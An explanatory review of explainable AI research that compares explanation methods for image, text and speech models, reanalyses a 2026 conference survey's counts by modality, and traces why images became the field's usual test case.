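# Explainable AI research across vision, language and speech

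## Explanation methods and the three kinds of input

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show why a trained model gave the output it gave. The field exists because nobody writes the rules by which a neural network recognises a horse or transcribes a sentence. A training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, and a person who reads those numbers learns almost nothing from them. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea of AI that a person can follow to a 1958 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy, and the abbreviation XAI to 2004. The best-known methods for neural networks date from the 2010s.

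An explanation method is a procedure for explaining why a trained model gave an output. The explanation may be local, covering one output (such as why the model labeled a particular photograph "horse"), or global, describing how the model works in general.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used such a method to examine an image classifier that recognised horses very well on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The method gave every pixel a score for its contribution to the label "horse". The high scores clustered in the lower left corner, away from the animal, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a small source tag. The classifier had learned to recognise the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a photograph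 of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the tags also appeared in the test photographs. The pixel scores alone only raised the suspicion that the classifier relied on the tag, and the cutting and pasting confirmed it.

### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the classifier after it was trained, without changing it, an approach called post-hoc explanation. The alternative is to build a model that is interpretable by design, which people can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree, or a weighted sum of a few named quantities.

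Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for the alternative in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. So any simpler explanation departs from the model somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Her example is a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a second model built to imitate the first could reproduce its predictions with a rule about race. A judge who took the imitation for an explanation would be wrong about how the first model made its predictions.

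Rudin's argument is strongest where the inputs already mean something, as age and number of past offences do. She holds that simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones on such inputs. A single pixel or sound-pressure measurement means nothing by itself, and a readable rule over thousands of them is hard to imagine. Rudin thinks designers can still build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. But in *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, concede that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable-by-design version, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

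In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "interpretable by design" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other. They give the example of attention, a mechanism in many language models that weights some words more heavily than others. Several researchers had interpreted these weights as a built-in explanation of the output, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

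### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. Some methods compute the scores from the model's internal gradients, and others from how the output changes when part of the input is removed. A heatmap displays the scores as colours over a photograph, a sentence or a spectrogram. In text, the explanation may also be a rationale, which is a span of words that a person or a model has marked as sufficient reason for a decision. A heatmap shows which parts of the input the model used, but not how it used them. Rudin shows two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

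Other methods describe the model's internal activity instead of the input. Concept-based explanations relate an output to concepts people can name, such as stripes or wheels. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning. In the horse classifier, a successful concept method might have found a feature for "writing in the corner".

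Explanation by example shows the user similar items from the labelled data, or the training items that most influenced the output. Here, the user would see a row of tagged photographs and would have to notice what they had in common.

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, removing the tag would have changed the label from "horse" to something else.

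Explanations in words look the most natural. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or a separate component can generate a sentence of justification. Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of using a separate component. Developers train it on explanations that people wrote, so it learns to produce text that people find convincing, and nothing in the training ties that text to the model's decision.

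### What the model receives

All of these kinds exist for images, text and speech alike. But "part of the input" is a different thing in each.

A model receives an image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Many recent models first cut the grid into square patches. *data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same training method for images, speech and text, cuts an image of this size into a sequence of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. A single pixel is meaningless to a viewer, but a cluster of pixels usually covers something the viewer can name, such as an ear or a wheel.

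A language model receives a sentence as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in data2vec). An ordinary sentence has about 20 tokens, so an attribution method assigns about 20 scores, compared with 150,528 for an image, and most of the tokens already mean something to a reader. However, a researcher can't alter a word slightly, the way they can slightly darken a pixel. Replacing one token with another may change the sentence's meaning or make it ungrammatical. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this makes tests that depend on very small changes to the input hard to apply to language.

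Speech begins as a waveform, a long list of sound pressure measurements. Speech models usually use 16,000 measurements, or samples, a second (16 kHz), so three seconds of speech contain 48,000 samples. Each sample lasts a sixteenth of a millisecond, too short for a listener to hear alone. Baevski and colleagues point out that speech has no ready-made vocabulary of units like the words of a text. Their model condenses the waveform into 50 internal vectors a second, or 150 for a three-second utterance, before the main part of the network processes it.

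Many models instead receive a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, uses one that records the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, according to the paper that introduced it, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). Three seconds of speech thus become a grid of about 300 by 80, or 24,000 values. Each of Whisper's 30-second training segments has 240,000 values, more than the image has.

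Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) stress in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* that the waveform and the spectrogram are two forms of the same signal. Software can convert either into the other, so researchers explaining a speech model can choose what to score, a choice that has no counterpart in text. They can assign scores to 48,000 samples, 24,000 spectrogram cells, 150 internal vectors or the handful of words that the person spoke. They often choose the form that is easiest to read. The model in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech* (2024) takes the raw waveform, but the study's researchers moved the scores to a spectrogram because explanations drawn on a waveform are hard to read.

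Methods that remove part of the input must also put something in its place. Researchers call such a removal or change a perturbation. The usual filler is a baseline, an input meant to be neutral and to stand for "feature absent": black for an image, a special mask token for text, silence for speech. None of these is quite neutral. A black square can resemble an object, and silence also occurs when a speaker pauses.

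### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliability

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model used. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. Reliability is whether a method gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement under similar conditions.

The horse photographs can show how an explanation may be plausible and reliable but unfaithful. An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that traces sharp changes of brightness without using a trained model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) notes that its drawings look strikingly like the output of some attribution methods and can pick out what seems relevant to the label. If someone ran an edge detector over one of the tagged photographs and presented the drawing as an explanation of the label "horse", the outline of horse and rider would dominate it, and most viewers would find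 it plausible. It would also be reliable, because an edge detector always draws the same lines for the same photograph. But it would be unfaithful, since the classifier had relied on the tag.

Reliability alone proves little, and efforts to improve it can mislead. *φ-Table* (2025) observes that smoothing an explanation to make it less sensitive to small changes does not necessarily keep it faithful. Studies also define "similar conditions" differently. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) runs the same explainer ten times on the same model and compares the results. Shen and colleagues instead train a model several times from different random starting points and compare explanations across the copies. This comparison assumes that copies with nearly identical outputs rely on the same evidence.

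Researchers can easily measure plausibility by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in it, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the highest-scoring parts of the input to see whether the output changes. These tests do not all measure the same thing, so a claim that a method is faithful is incomplete unless it names the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three definitions of faithfulness and shows that no two of them always rank explanations in the same order.

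### Three things that may carry over

In *Explainable AI*, a survey arranged by type of media, Gohel, Singh and Mohanty (2021) warn that a method applicable to one medium may not be effective for another. The warning is sensible, but "effective" is too broad. A method's procedure may carry over from images to speech, and so may findings about its faithfulness or its usefulness to people, but evidence that one of these carries over is not evidence that the others do.

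The procedure is the part of an explanation method that transfers most easily between kinds of input. A spectrogram is an array of numbers, like a photograph, so audio researchers can analyse it with software written for images, and *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that they commonly do. But the procedure may still need considerable adjustment for each kind of input. The data2vec system, which is not an explanation method, hides parts of the input during training, and its developers had to decide separately what to hide in each case: blocks of neighbouring patches in images, runs of ten consecutive time steps in speech, and single tokens in text. Anyone who explains a model by removing parts of its input faces the same decision, and different choices can produce different explanations.

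A finding about faithfulness applies much more narrowly, to a method used on a particular model and task and assessed by a particular test. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a method might be faithful for judging the sentiment of film reviews but unfaithful for answering questions, though both are text tasks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise warns that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. If a finding may not hold across tasks within one domain, there is little reason to presume that it holds across domains, such as from photographs to sound. This matters more because researchers demonstrate their methods far more often on images than on speech.

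Usefulness is also a separate property, because it depends on who is using the explanation and what they are trying to do. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a faithful explanation that is useless: a counterfactual that correctly describes a model's decision but would require the applicant to be a different age. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

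Explanations are also easier to read for some of the three kinds of input than for others. Nearly everyone can see what a patch of colour on a photograph covers, and any reader can understand a highlighted word, but few people can look at a bright region of a spectrogram and know which sound it represents. If a study found that heatmaps on photographs helped people, part of that result would come from how easy the heatmaps are to read, whatever the quality of the scores. Some audio researchers have tried to avoid the difficulty with spectrograms by presenting the explanation as sound, arguing that people may find this easier to interpret. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) describes these "audible heatmaps".

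## How explainability research divides between images, text and speech

Moshkovitz and colleagues provide the most direct recent evidence that explainability research favours images. They searched NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main general machine learning conferences, for papers about explaining models. Of the 617 papers they found, 46% demonstrated an application in computer vision, 26% in language processing, and under 1% in speech.

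The order is almost certainly right for those three conferences, but the sizes of the gaps are less certain. The speech figure is too narrow to support a claim about explainability research as a whole.

### The count at three machine-learning conferences

Moshkovitz and colleagues started with abstracts that contained the word "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to select the papers that claimed to be mainly about explaining machine-learning models, and then to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. They used it only to record what papers claim, not to check whether the claims hold up, so a paper counts towards the 46% if it claims to demonstrate an application in vision, even if the demonstration is weak.

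The survey's main purpose was to show that the field produces methods faster than it defines or tests them, and the split between images, text and speech was a side result. Of the papers surveyed, 77% proposed a new method, while 11% gave a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. The most common topic was concept-based explanation (31%), followed by mechanistic interpretability (19%), which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations, and feature attribution (18%).

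Moshkovitz and colleagues report the answers as fractions for each conference and year, from which the number of papers can be calculated. At NeurIPS 2023, for example, the fractions for vision, language and speech are consistent with 66, 26 and 1 of 114 papers.

| Conference | Papers (inferred) | Vision | Language | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 114 | 57.9% (66) | 22.8% (26) | 0.9% (1) |
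| NeurIPS 2024 | 126 | 43.7% (55) | 23.0% (29) | 0% |
| ICML 2023 | 38 | 44.7% (17) | 10.5% (4) | 2.6% (1) |
| ICML 2024 | 81 | 46.9% (38) | 32.1% (26) | 0% |
| ICLR 2024 | 92 | 38.0% (35) | 31.5% (29) | 0% |
| ICLR 2025 | 163 | 43.6% (71) | 34.4% (56) | 0.6% (1) |
| All six | 614 | 45.9% (282) | 27.7% (170) | 0.5% (3) |

The inferred total is three short of the stated 617, which is close enough for this purpose. The share given as "under 1%" is three papers.

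The published percentages are simple averages across the six conferences, so the 38 papers from ICML 2023 together carry as much weight as the 163 from ICLR 2025. This is a small flaw, since counting every paper equally raises language's share from 26% to 28%, lowers speech's from 0.7% to 0.5%, and barely changes vision's.

The three categories cover at most 455 of the 614 papers, and fewer if some papers appear in more than one category. At least a quarter of the papers therefore demonstrated nothing in vision, language or speech recognition. Some of these presumably worked with tables or graphs, and others were theoretical.

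### Whether language is gaining

Language's share of explainability papers rose from 31.5% at ICLR 2024 to 34.4% at ICLR 2025, and did not change at NeurIPS. It tripled at ICML, but from a starting point of four papers. The gap between NeurIPS 2023, where the share was 22.8%, and ICLR 2025 therefore mostly reflects a difference between the conferences rather than rapid growth.

A fairer comparison pools the earlier meetings of all the conferences and compares them with the later meetings. Language's share then rises from 24% to 30%, and vision's falls from 48% to 44%. If the underlying shares had not changed, a language gain this large would still occur by chance about one time in nine. So language is probably gaining, but two meetings of each conference are too few to establish a trend.

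The share of papers on language varied more between conferences than the answer to any of the other 19 questions. Moshkovitz and colleagues call their results "remarkably stable" across conferences, which is fair for user studies, found in 9% to 11% of the papers each time, but describes language poorly.

### What counted as vision, language or speech

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input and can answer a written question about a photograph, for example. Moshkovitz and colleagues instructed Gemini to classify such models as vision, not language. A paper on how one of these models interprets the wording of a question would therefore count toward the vision figure but not the language figure. The published fractions do not separate these papers out, so the size of the effect is unknown.

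The language question probably misses other papers too. To check their main survey, the researchers applied the same questions to 2025 papers from CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, and ACL, the leading language processing conference. Every CVPR paper counted as a vision application, but only 77% of the ACL papers counted as a language application. Another 12.5% or so of the ACL papers counted as vision, and many of these probably involved vision-language models. At least one ACL paper in ten counted as neither.

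The likely reason is that the question was about "downstream applications", meaning practical tasks, and a paper that studies how a language model works internally may have none to report. If the question missed language papers at the same rate in the main survey, the language share at the three general conferences would be about 36% instead of 28%, and vision's lead would fall from 18 percentage points to about 10. This correction is rough, since ACL papers may differ from language papers elsewhere.

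The speech figure has a more serious problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that less than 1% of papers showed "speech or audio-related applications", but they asked Gemini whether a paper demonstrated applications in speech recognition, the task of turning spoken words into text. Recognising a speaker's identity or mood, detecting an illness from the voice, and telling a siren from a dog's bark are different tasks. Taken literally, the question would exclude Shen and colleagues' work on speech classification and the study of Parkinson's detection from speech.

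The three papers are thus a count for speech recognition, and the survey gives no figure for speech and audio together. Even if the combined count were five times higher, it would be only 15 papers, or about 2.4%, still far behind language. The "under 1%" figure therefore does not cover all research on sound.

### How far to trust the language model's answers

Gemini answered 20 questions about each of 617 papers, giving more than 12,000 answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of these by hand, each for a randomly chosen paper and question, and agreed with 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The sample also averages little more than one answer per question, too few to show which questions Gemini handled badly.

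Errors of this kind are unlikely to have created vision's lead. If Gemini mistook "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes" equally often on both questions, the mistakes would pull both shares towards 50% and make the gap look smaller than it is. Only errors that favoured vision could inflate the gap, and the rule about vision-language models is more likely to have done that than random mistakes.

The low count for speech suggests that Gemini wrongly labeled few papers as speech research. If it had made that mistake for 12% of the papers, the survey would show about 70 speech papers instead of three. It may also have missed a few real speech papers, which would matter with such a small total.

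The keyword search came before any of this and could matter more. It excluded every paper whose abstract contained none of the four words. A researcher who trains a small classifier to find out what information a speech model stores may call the work "probing" or "analysis" and never use the word "interpretability". If such habits differ between vision, language and speech, the search over-represents whichever field uses the four words most.

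### Vision leads or trails depending on the denominator

In the same check on CVPR and ACL, however, explainability papers were about twice as common at ACL, the main language conference, as at CVPR, the main vision conference. Moshkovitz and colleagues identified 79 explainability papers among the 2,871 that CVPR accepted (2.8%) and 108 among the 1,978 at ACL (5.5%).

For most of their questions, the researchers report percentages that fit 26 CVPR papers and 56 ACL papers instead of 79 and 108, perhaps because a later step removed the rest. The smaller numbers would put explainability at 0.9% of CVPR papers and 2.8% of ACL papers, which makes the relative difference larger.

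The two results are compatible because they measure shares of different totals. Vision has the largest share of explainability papers at the general conferences, while language leads at the specialist conferences when explainability papers are counted as a share of everything each community publishes. Vision could lead the first count because images are common throughout machine-learning research. If images appeared in 46% of all NeurIPS papers, explainability researchers would be no more likely to use them than other researchers. The survey covers only explainability papers, so it cannot rule this out.

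The choice of conferences also affects the totals. Adding CVPR and ACL to the other six gives 315 vision papers and 213 language papers out of 696, or 45% and 31%. Including EMNLP, another large language conference, would presumably narrow the gap further, while including ICCV, another large vision conference, would widen it.

### The missing speech conferences

By this count, CVPR and ACL had no speech papers, which is unsurprising because CVPR is about images and ACL is mostly about text. Speech researchers have their own large conferences, chiefly Interspeech and ICASSP, but Moshkovitz and colleagues covered neither.

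If a speech conference accepted 1,000 papers and explainability were as common there as at CVPR, it would contribute about 28 explainability papers in one year. At ACL's rate, it would contribute about 55. Either number is many times larger than the three speech papers in the whole main survey. It would be wrong to infer from those three that speech researchers neglect explanation, just as it would be wrong to infer that vision researchers neglect it because a survey of only Interspeech found almost nothing about photographs.

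The count does support the claim that general machine-learning papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR very rarely demonstrate an explanation method on speech recognition. Methods meant for every kind of input often appear at these conferences first, as two widely used attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, did in 2017. A speech researcher who adopts such a method will therefore usually have to provide the evidence that it works on speech.

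### The pattern from 2014 to 2020

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) read and reviewed earlier papers in the same literature for *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers from twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". Of 606 results, they kept 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, and 312 of these introduced a new one.

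Among the 312 papers, images, text and tables were the most common inputs. Most papers that presented explanations as heatmaps used images, while most that gave explanations in words used text. Scores for individual features appeared with every type of data. The preferred kinds of explanation therefore already differed between images and text, so a count of explainability papers across the two domains combines rather different kinds of work.

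Speech does not appear in these results because it had no category. Nauta and colleagues sorted inputs into images, text, tables, graphs, time series, video, tables of users and items, "other", and methods that work on any data. A paper about speech could have gone under time series, "other", or images if the model read spectrograms. Their twelve conferences included two on vision (CVPR and ICCV), one on language (ACL) and none on speech. The 2026 survey has the same gap, so agreement between the two reviews adds little evidence that explainability research on speech is rare.

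Both reviews put images and text among the leading inputs. Their agreement is more convincing here because people sorted the papers in one review, a language model sorted those in the other, and the periods they cover do not overlap.

Nauta and colleagues mainly examined how researchers evaluated their methods. A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing. About 58% evaluated their methods quantitatively. User studies appeared in 22%, and fewer than a quarter of those involved experts in the field where the model would be used. Papers relied less on anecdotes over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

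The choice of conferences may explain much of the difference between that 20% and the 11% in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have lost interest in users. Nauta and colleagues included CVPR and ACL, where user studies still appeared in 19% and 20% of explainability papers, respectively, in 2025. The low figure comes from the three general conferences.

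### Image classification within vision

"Vision" includes classifying images, finding and outlining objects, generating pictures and, under Moshkovitz and colleagues' rule, anything that a vision-language model does. The horse classifier that relied on a source tag is an example of image classification, the task most people associate with heatmaps. None of the 20 questions separates classification from the other vision tasks, so classification accounts for at most 46%, and its exact share is unknown.

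Other reviews give partial evidence for the plausible claim that image classification makes up most of the vision work. Nauta and colleagues found that 63% of the papers introducing a method explained a classifier, but that figure combines classifiers of photographs with classifiers of film reviews and loan applications. *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* covers 130 recent papers from leading conferences and journals, and 81 code repositories. It is limited to convolutional neural networks, the models that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Because it includes only image classification, it cannot show what fraction of explainability research that task makes up. Image classification is clearly a common test case, but its share of the vision work has still not been counted.

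### Applied research follows a different pattern

The conference surveys mostly cover researchers who invent explanation methods. Those who apply existing methods to practical problems tend to publish elsewhere, and they choose different data.

*Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) covers 512 journal articles published between January 2021 and February 2024. Its two reviewers excluded most articles that only proposed a new method, so it should overlap little with the conference surveys. Health was the largest field of application, and cancer, COVID-19 and medical imaging were prominent topics. About 70% of the models were classifiers.

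The review counts articles by field, which does not reliably show what type of data they use. A health article may explain predictions made from a chest X-ray, a table of blood tests or a recording of a patient's voice. Speech research is especially easy to miss in the field totals. The reviewers mention one article under language processing, on recognising emotions from speech, and another under security, on detecting faked voices.

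Tables probably make up a large part of applied work, perhaps the largest, though the reviewers do not give a figure. The most common methods were SHAP and LIME, both based on perturbation. The reviewers found that applied researchers often use these two methods for tables and often use gradient-based methods for images. Tree-based models, which researchers mostly use on tables, appeared in 37% of the articles.

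More than 58% of the 512 articles did not evaluate their explanations. To judge whether a method is faithful on their kind of data, these researchers rely almost entirely on evidence that others gathered, often on a different kind of data.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers studies in which users evaluated the explanations, and counts them by data type. Tabular data was the most common, with 35 studies, followed by images (27), time series (12), video (8), graphs (7), text (4) and audio (1). A study could count under more than one type.

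Images outnumber text here by nearly seven to one, a far wider gap than at the machine-learning conferences, but they are not the most common data type. Hospitals hold large numbers of scans and structured records, so the ranking may reflect what medical models usually work with as much as what researchers prefer to explain. The count of one audio study is harder to dismiss than the count of three papers in the conference survey, because the reviewers gave audio its own category and did not restrict it to speech recognition. But it covers only one field, so it doesn't show how common explanations of speech models are outside medicine.

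## Why images became the usual test case

The earliest explanations of AI systems were sentences. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes programs of the 1970s and 1980s that ran on explicit rules and were meant to express their goals and strategies in words. Schwalbe and Finzel write that these expert systems lost popularity in the 1990s because much of what experts know is implicit and hard to build into a program. The neural networks that later replaced them had no explicit rules that could be read out as explanations.

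Images became the usual test case after 2012, when a convolutional network won the contest built around ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that researchers had little understanding of how such networks performed so well, and that without this knowledge they could only build better ones by trial and error.

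### Image explanations from 2013 to 2016

Zeiler and Fergus traced strong responses inside a network back to the pixels that had caused them. The tracing showed that one internal feature, which responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, was detecting the grass in the background. They also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the output changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left a ball visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". The visualizations also revealed faults in the first two layers of the 2012 network, and a version with smaller filters classified images more accurately.

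A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, rated each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the network's score for a class. They called the result a saliency map, a name researchers still use for this kind of heatmap. They credited a similar technique from 2010, and their contribution was to apply the idea to a large ImageNet classifier.

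*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation maps, which show the image regions that count towards a given class. The method required replacing a network's final layers and retraining it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works without these changes, so researchers could use it to explain existing convolutional networks, including those that write captions or answer questions about images.

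LIME, which came out between these two, does not fit a history in which images came first. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to explain any classifier, and they tested it mainly on text. Their simulated users judged classifiers of book and DVD reviews, and two of their three experiments with people used messages about Christianity and atheism. Images appeared in one demonstration and in the third experiment, where 27 graduate students examined a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Text also took less computing time. On a laptop, LIME explained a prediction by a random forest, one of the models they used for text, in under three seconds, while explaining one by an image network took about ten minutes.

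Yet researchers seem to remember the field's history as more centred on images than it was. Schwalbe and Finzel list LIME among the methods prominent "especially in computer vision". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of explanation research on language models, likewise cites Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 work in a list of methods that highlight pixels.

### What text and speech researchers had

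Text researchers in these years occasionally borrowed saliency maps from vision, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, but mostly asked other questions. After 2013 many studied the geometry of word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. From 2016 they published focused studies of the grammar networks had learned. They also probed models with small classifiers and examined attention weights and single neurons.

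Many of these researchers struggled to find an audience at first. That changed with BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models that began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the ACL conferences. ACL added a main conference track on the subject in 2020. Language researchers borrowed heatmap methods from vision a few years after they appeared there. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) compares nine methods, including a text version of Grad-CAM.

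There is less research on speech. Yonatan Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis, which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, analysed the internal representations of speech recognisers and translation systems. Other researchers built AudioMNIST, a set of spoken digits modelled on MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits. They used it to try out layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method already established on images.

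### Machine learning already leaned towards images

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that explanation research inherited its preference for images from machine learning as a whole, where researchers treated image classification as core research and language as an application. At ICML in 2020, more than three times as many papers referenced the vision conference CVPR as referenced any of the ACL conferences.

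This supports the possibility raised earlier that explanation researchers simply used the same kind of data as their colleagues. But citations measure data use only indirectly, and the count does not explain why images dominated in the first place.

Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) say in *What You Read is What You Classify* that images became the usual test case because pixel values are continuous and people can readily interpret a piece of an image. They don't test this claim. No study appears to have tested any of the proposed causes directly, for instance by checking whether explanation papers on text multiplied once researchers could download good text models. The evidence for each cause is therefore mostly what researchers did and when.

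### Shared classifiers

By 2016 a researcher could try a new explanation method on images without training a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues took VGG-16, a well-known ImageNet classifier, from a public collection called the Caffe Model Zoo. Ribeiro and colleagues used Google's pretrained Inception network.

Using shared classifiers was not yet the practice in 2013. Zeiler and Fergus trained their own network for around 12 days on a single graphics card, and Simonyan and colleagues also trained their own. Shared classifiers therefore cannot explain why researchers started with images, though they may explain why researchers stayed with them. The ImageNet photographs are a better candidate, because both teams used them from the beginning.

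Text researchers had fewer trained models to share in 2016, but they also needed them less. Ribeiro and colleagues could train their own sentiment classifiers on only 1,600 reviews each. The closest equivalents of VGG-16 for text came in 2018 and 2019, with language models such as BERT and with the Transformers software library from the company Hugging Face.

Explanation research on text grew at the same time, which would be expected if shared models attract it. But the new models also performed far better than the old ones, and researchers may want to explain whatever has just started to work. Both changes happened together, so the dates can't show which one led to the growth. The same problem applies to images in 2012 and to speech, where widely shared general models such as Whisper are more recent still.

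### Explanations that a viewer can judge at a glance

Explanations of image networks were easy to evaluate, though they were not evaluated well, because anyone can see whether a heatmap covers the dog in a photo. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls the subjective reading of such pictures a major limitation, because the people judging a visualisation were typically its inventors. It is reasonable to infer that the inventors chose images because the explanations were easy to evaluate.

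Explanations of text can be nearly as easy to read as explanations of images. *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation* (2022) applies one method to images, speech and film reviews, and describes the words it highlights as intuitive. Berman and colleagues object that the important words in a sentence are often far apart and that common methods score each word separately. They argue that this makes the result harder to read than a highlighted patch on a photograph.

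Their objection is fair, but they also claim that no easily understood method exists for text, and experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues count against this. The researchers showed LIME's highlighted words to online workers with no machine-learning expertise and asked which words the classifier should ignore. After three rounds of deletions, which took about 11 minutes in total, the classifier worked much better on new web pages.

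Speech is at a real disadvantage because readers of a paper can see an image but can't hear a recording. The 2022 paper's speech example joins two spoken commands, "right" and "cat", into one recording, much as its image example uses a photograph containing a horse and a zebra. According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, audio researchers have mostly presented their explanations as pictures or numbers anyway, so their readers have to judge sounds without hearing them.

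### Object boxes as a cheap answer key

ImageNet also came with boxes drawn around objects, for a contest in which programs had to locate objects as well as identify them. Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps for this task by turning each map into a box. They got 46.4% of the test images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the boxes. Their result was respectable given that their network had learned only from class labels.

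Zhou et al. and Selvaraju et al. then used the same boxes to score their own heatmaps. Someone else had already paid for the boxes, so scoring a new heatmap numerically cost almost nothing.

Text had a comparable resource earlier. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) cites 2007 work by Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko on using annotators' rationales to improve text classifiers. Such rationales can be used to check whether an explanation highlights the right words, much as boxes are used to check heatmaps. Text still did not become the usual test case, so having this resource was evidently not enough on its own.

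To test explanations on speech, researchers can join recordings of separate words, such as "right" and "cat", so that they know exactly where one word stops and the other starts. But there seems to have been no large, shared set of such recordings that explanation researchers agreed to use.

### Pixels can fade, but tokens cannot

Berman and colleagues say that one reason methods built for images do not transfer directly to text is that researchers can darken a pixel slightly but cannot make such a small change to a token. The early image papers relied on this property of images. Zeiler and Fergus covered regions with grey, and Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out patches. In both cases the result was still an image the network could process.

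Berman and colleagues' own method avoids the problem. A model first converts each token into a vector, and the method shrinks that vector, which weakens the token's influence without turning it into a different token. A second network learns how much to shrink each vector so that the classifier can still classify the input.

One study tested fading out unimportant tokens on a classifier that assigns DNA sequences to groups of organisms. Like text, DNA sequences consist of tokens. Accuracy on the four broadest groups was 98.4% with the fading, compared with 99.1% for the full sequences. Rounding the fading so that each token was either fully present or fully absent reduced accuracy to 76.4%.

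That drop is the closest thing to experimental evidence for any of the causes. It suggests that partial removal matters, at least for this method. But the second network had learned to fade tokens, so rounding its output afterwards was a harsh test. A network trained from the start to make all-or-nothing choices might have done better. The experiment also had no image classifier for comparison.

Continuous inputs may explain why researchers chose images over text, but not why they chose images over speech. Sound is also continuous, and a researcher can turn down part of a recording as easily as darken part of a photograph. If continuity were the main reason for the popularity of images, speech should have been popular too.

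### Demand from medicine

Doctors who use a model to read scans have good reason to want to know what it looked at, and Gohel and colleagues give diagnosing disease from a CT scan as an example of where explanations matter. This is evidence that explanations are needed, but it does not show that the need led researchers to focus on images.

The timing suggests that medical imaging was not the initial reason images became the usual test case. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to understand and improve ImageNet classifiers, and Simonyan and colleagues wanted to see what such a network had learned about how objects look. Ribeiro and colleagues did open with a medical example, but it used a list of symptoms pointing to flu, not an image.

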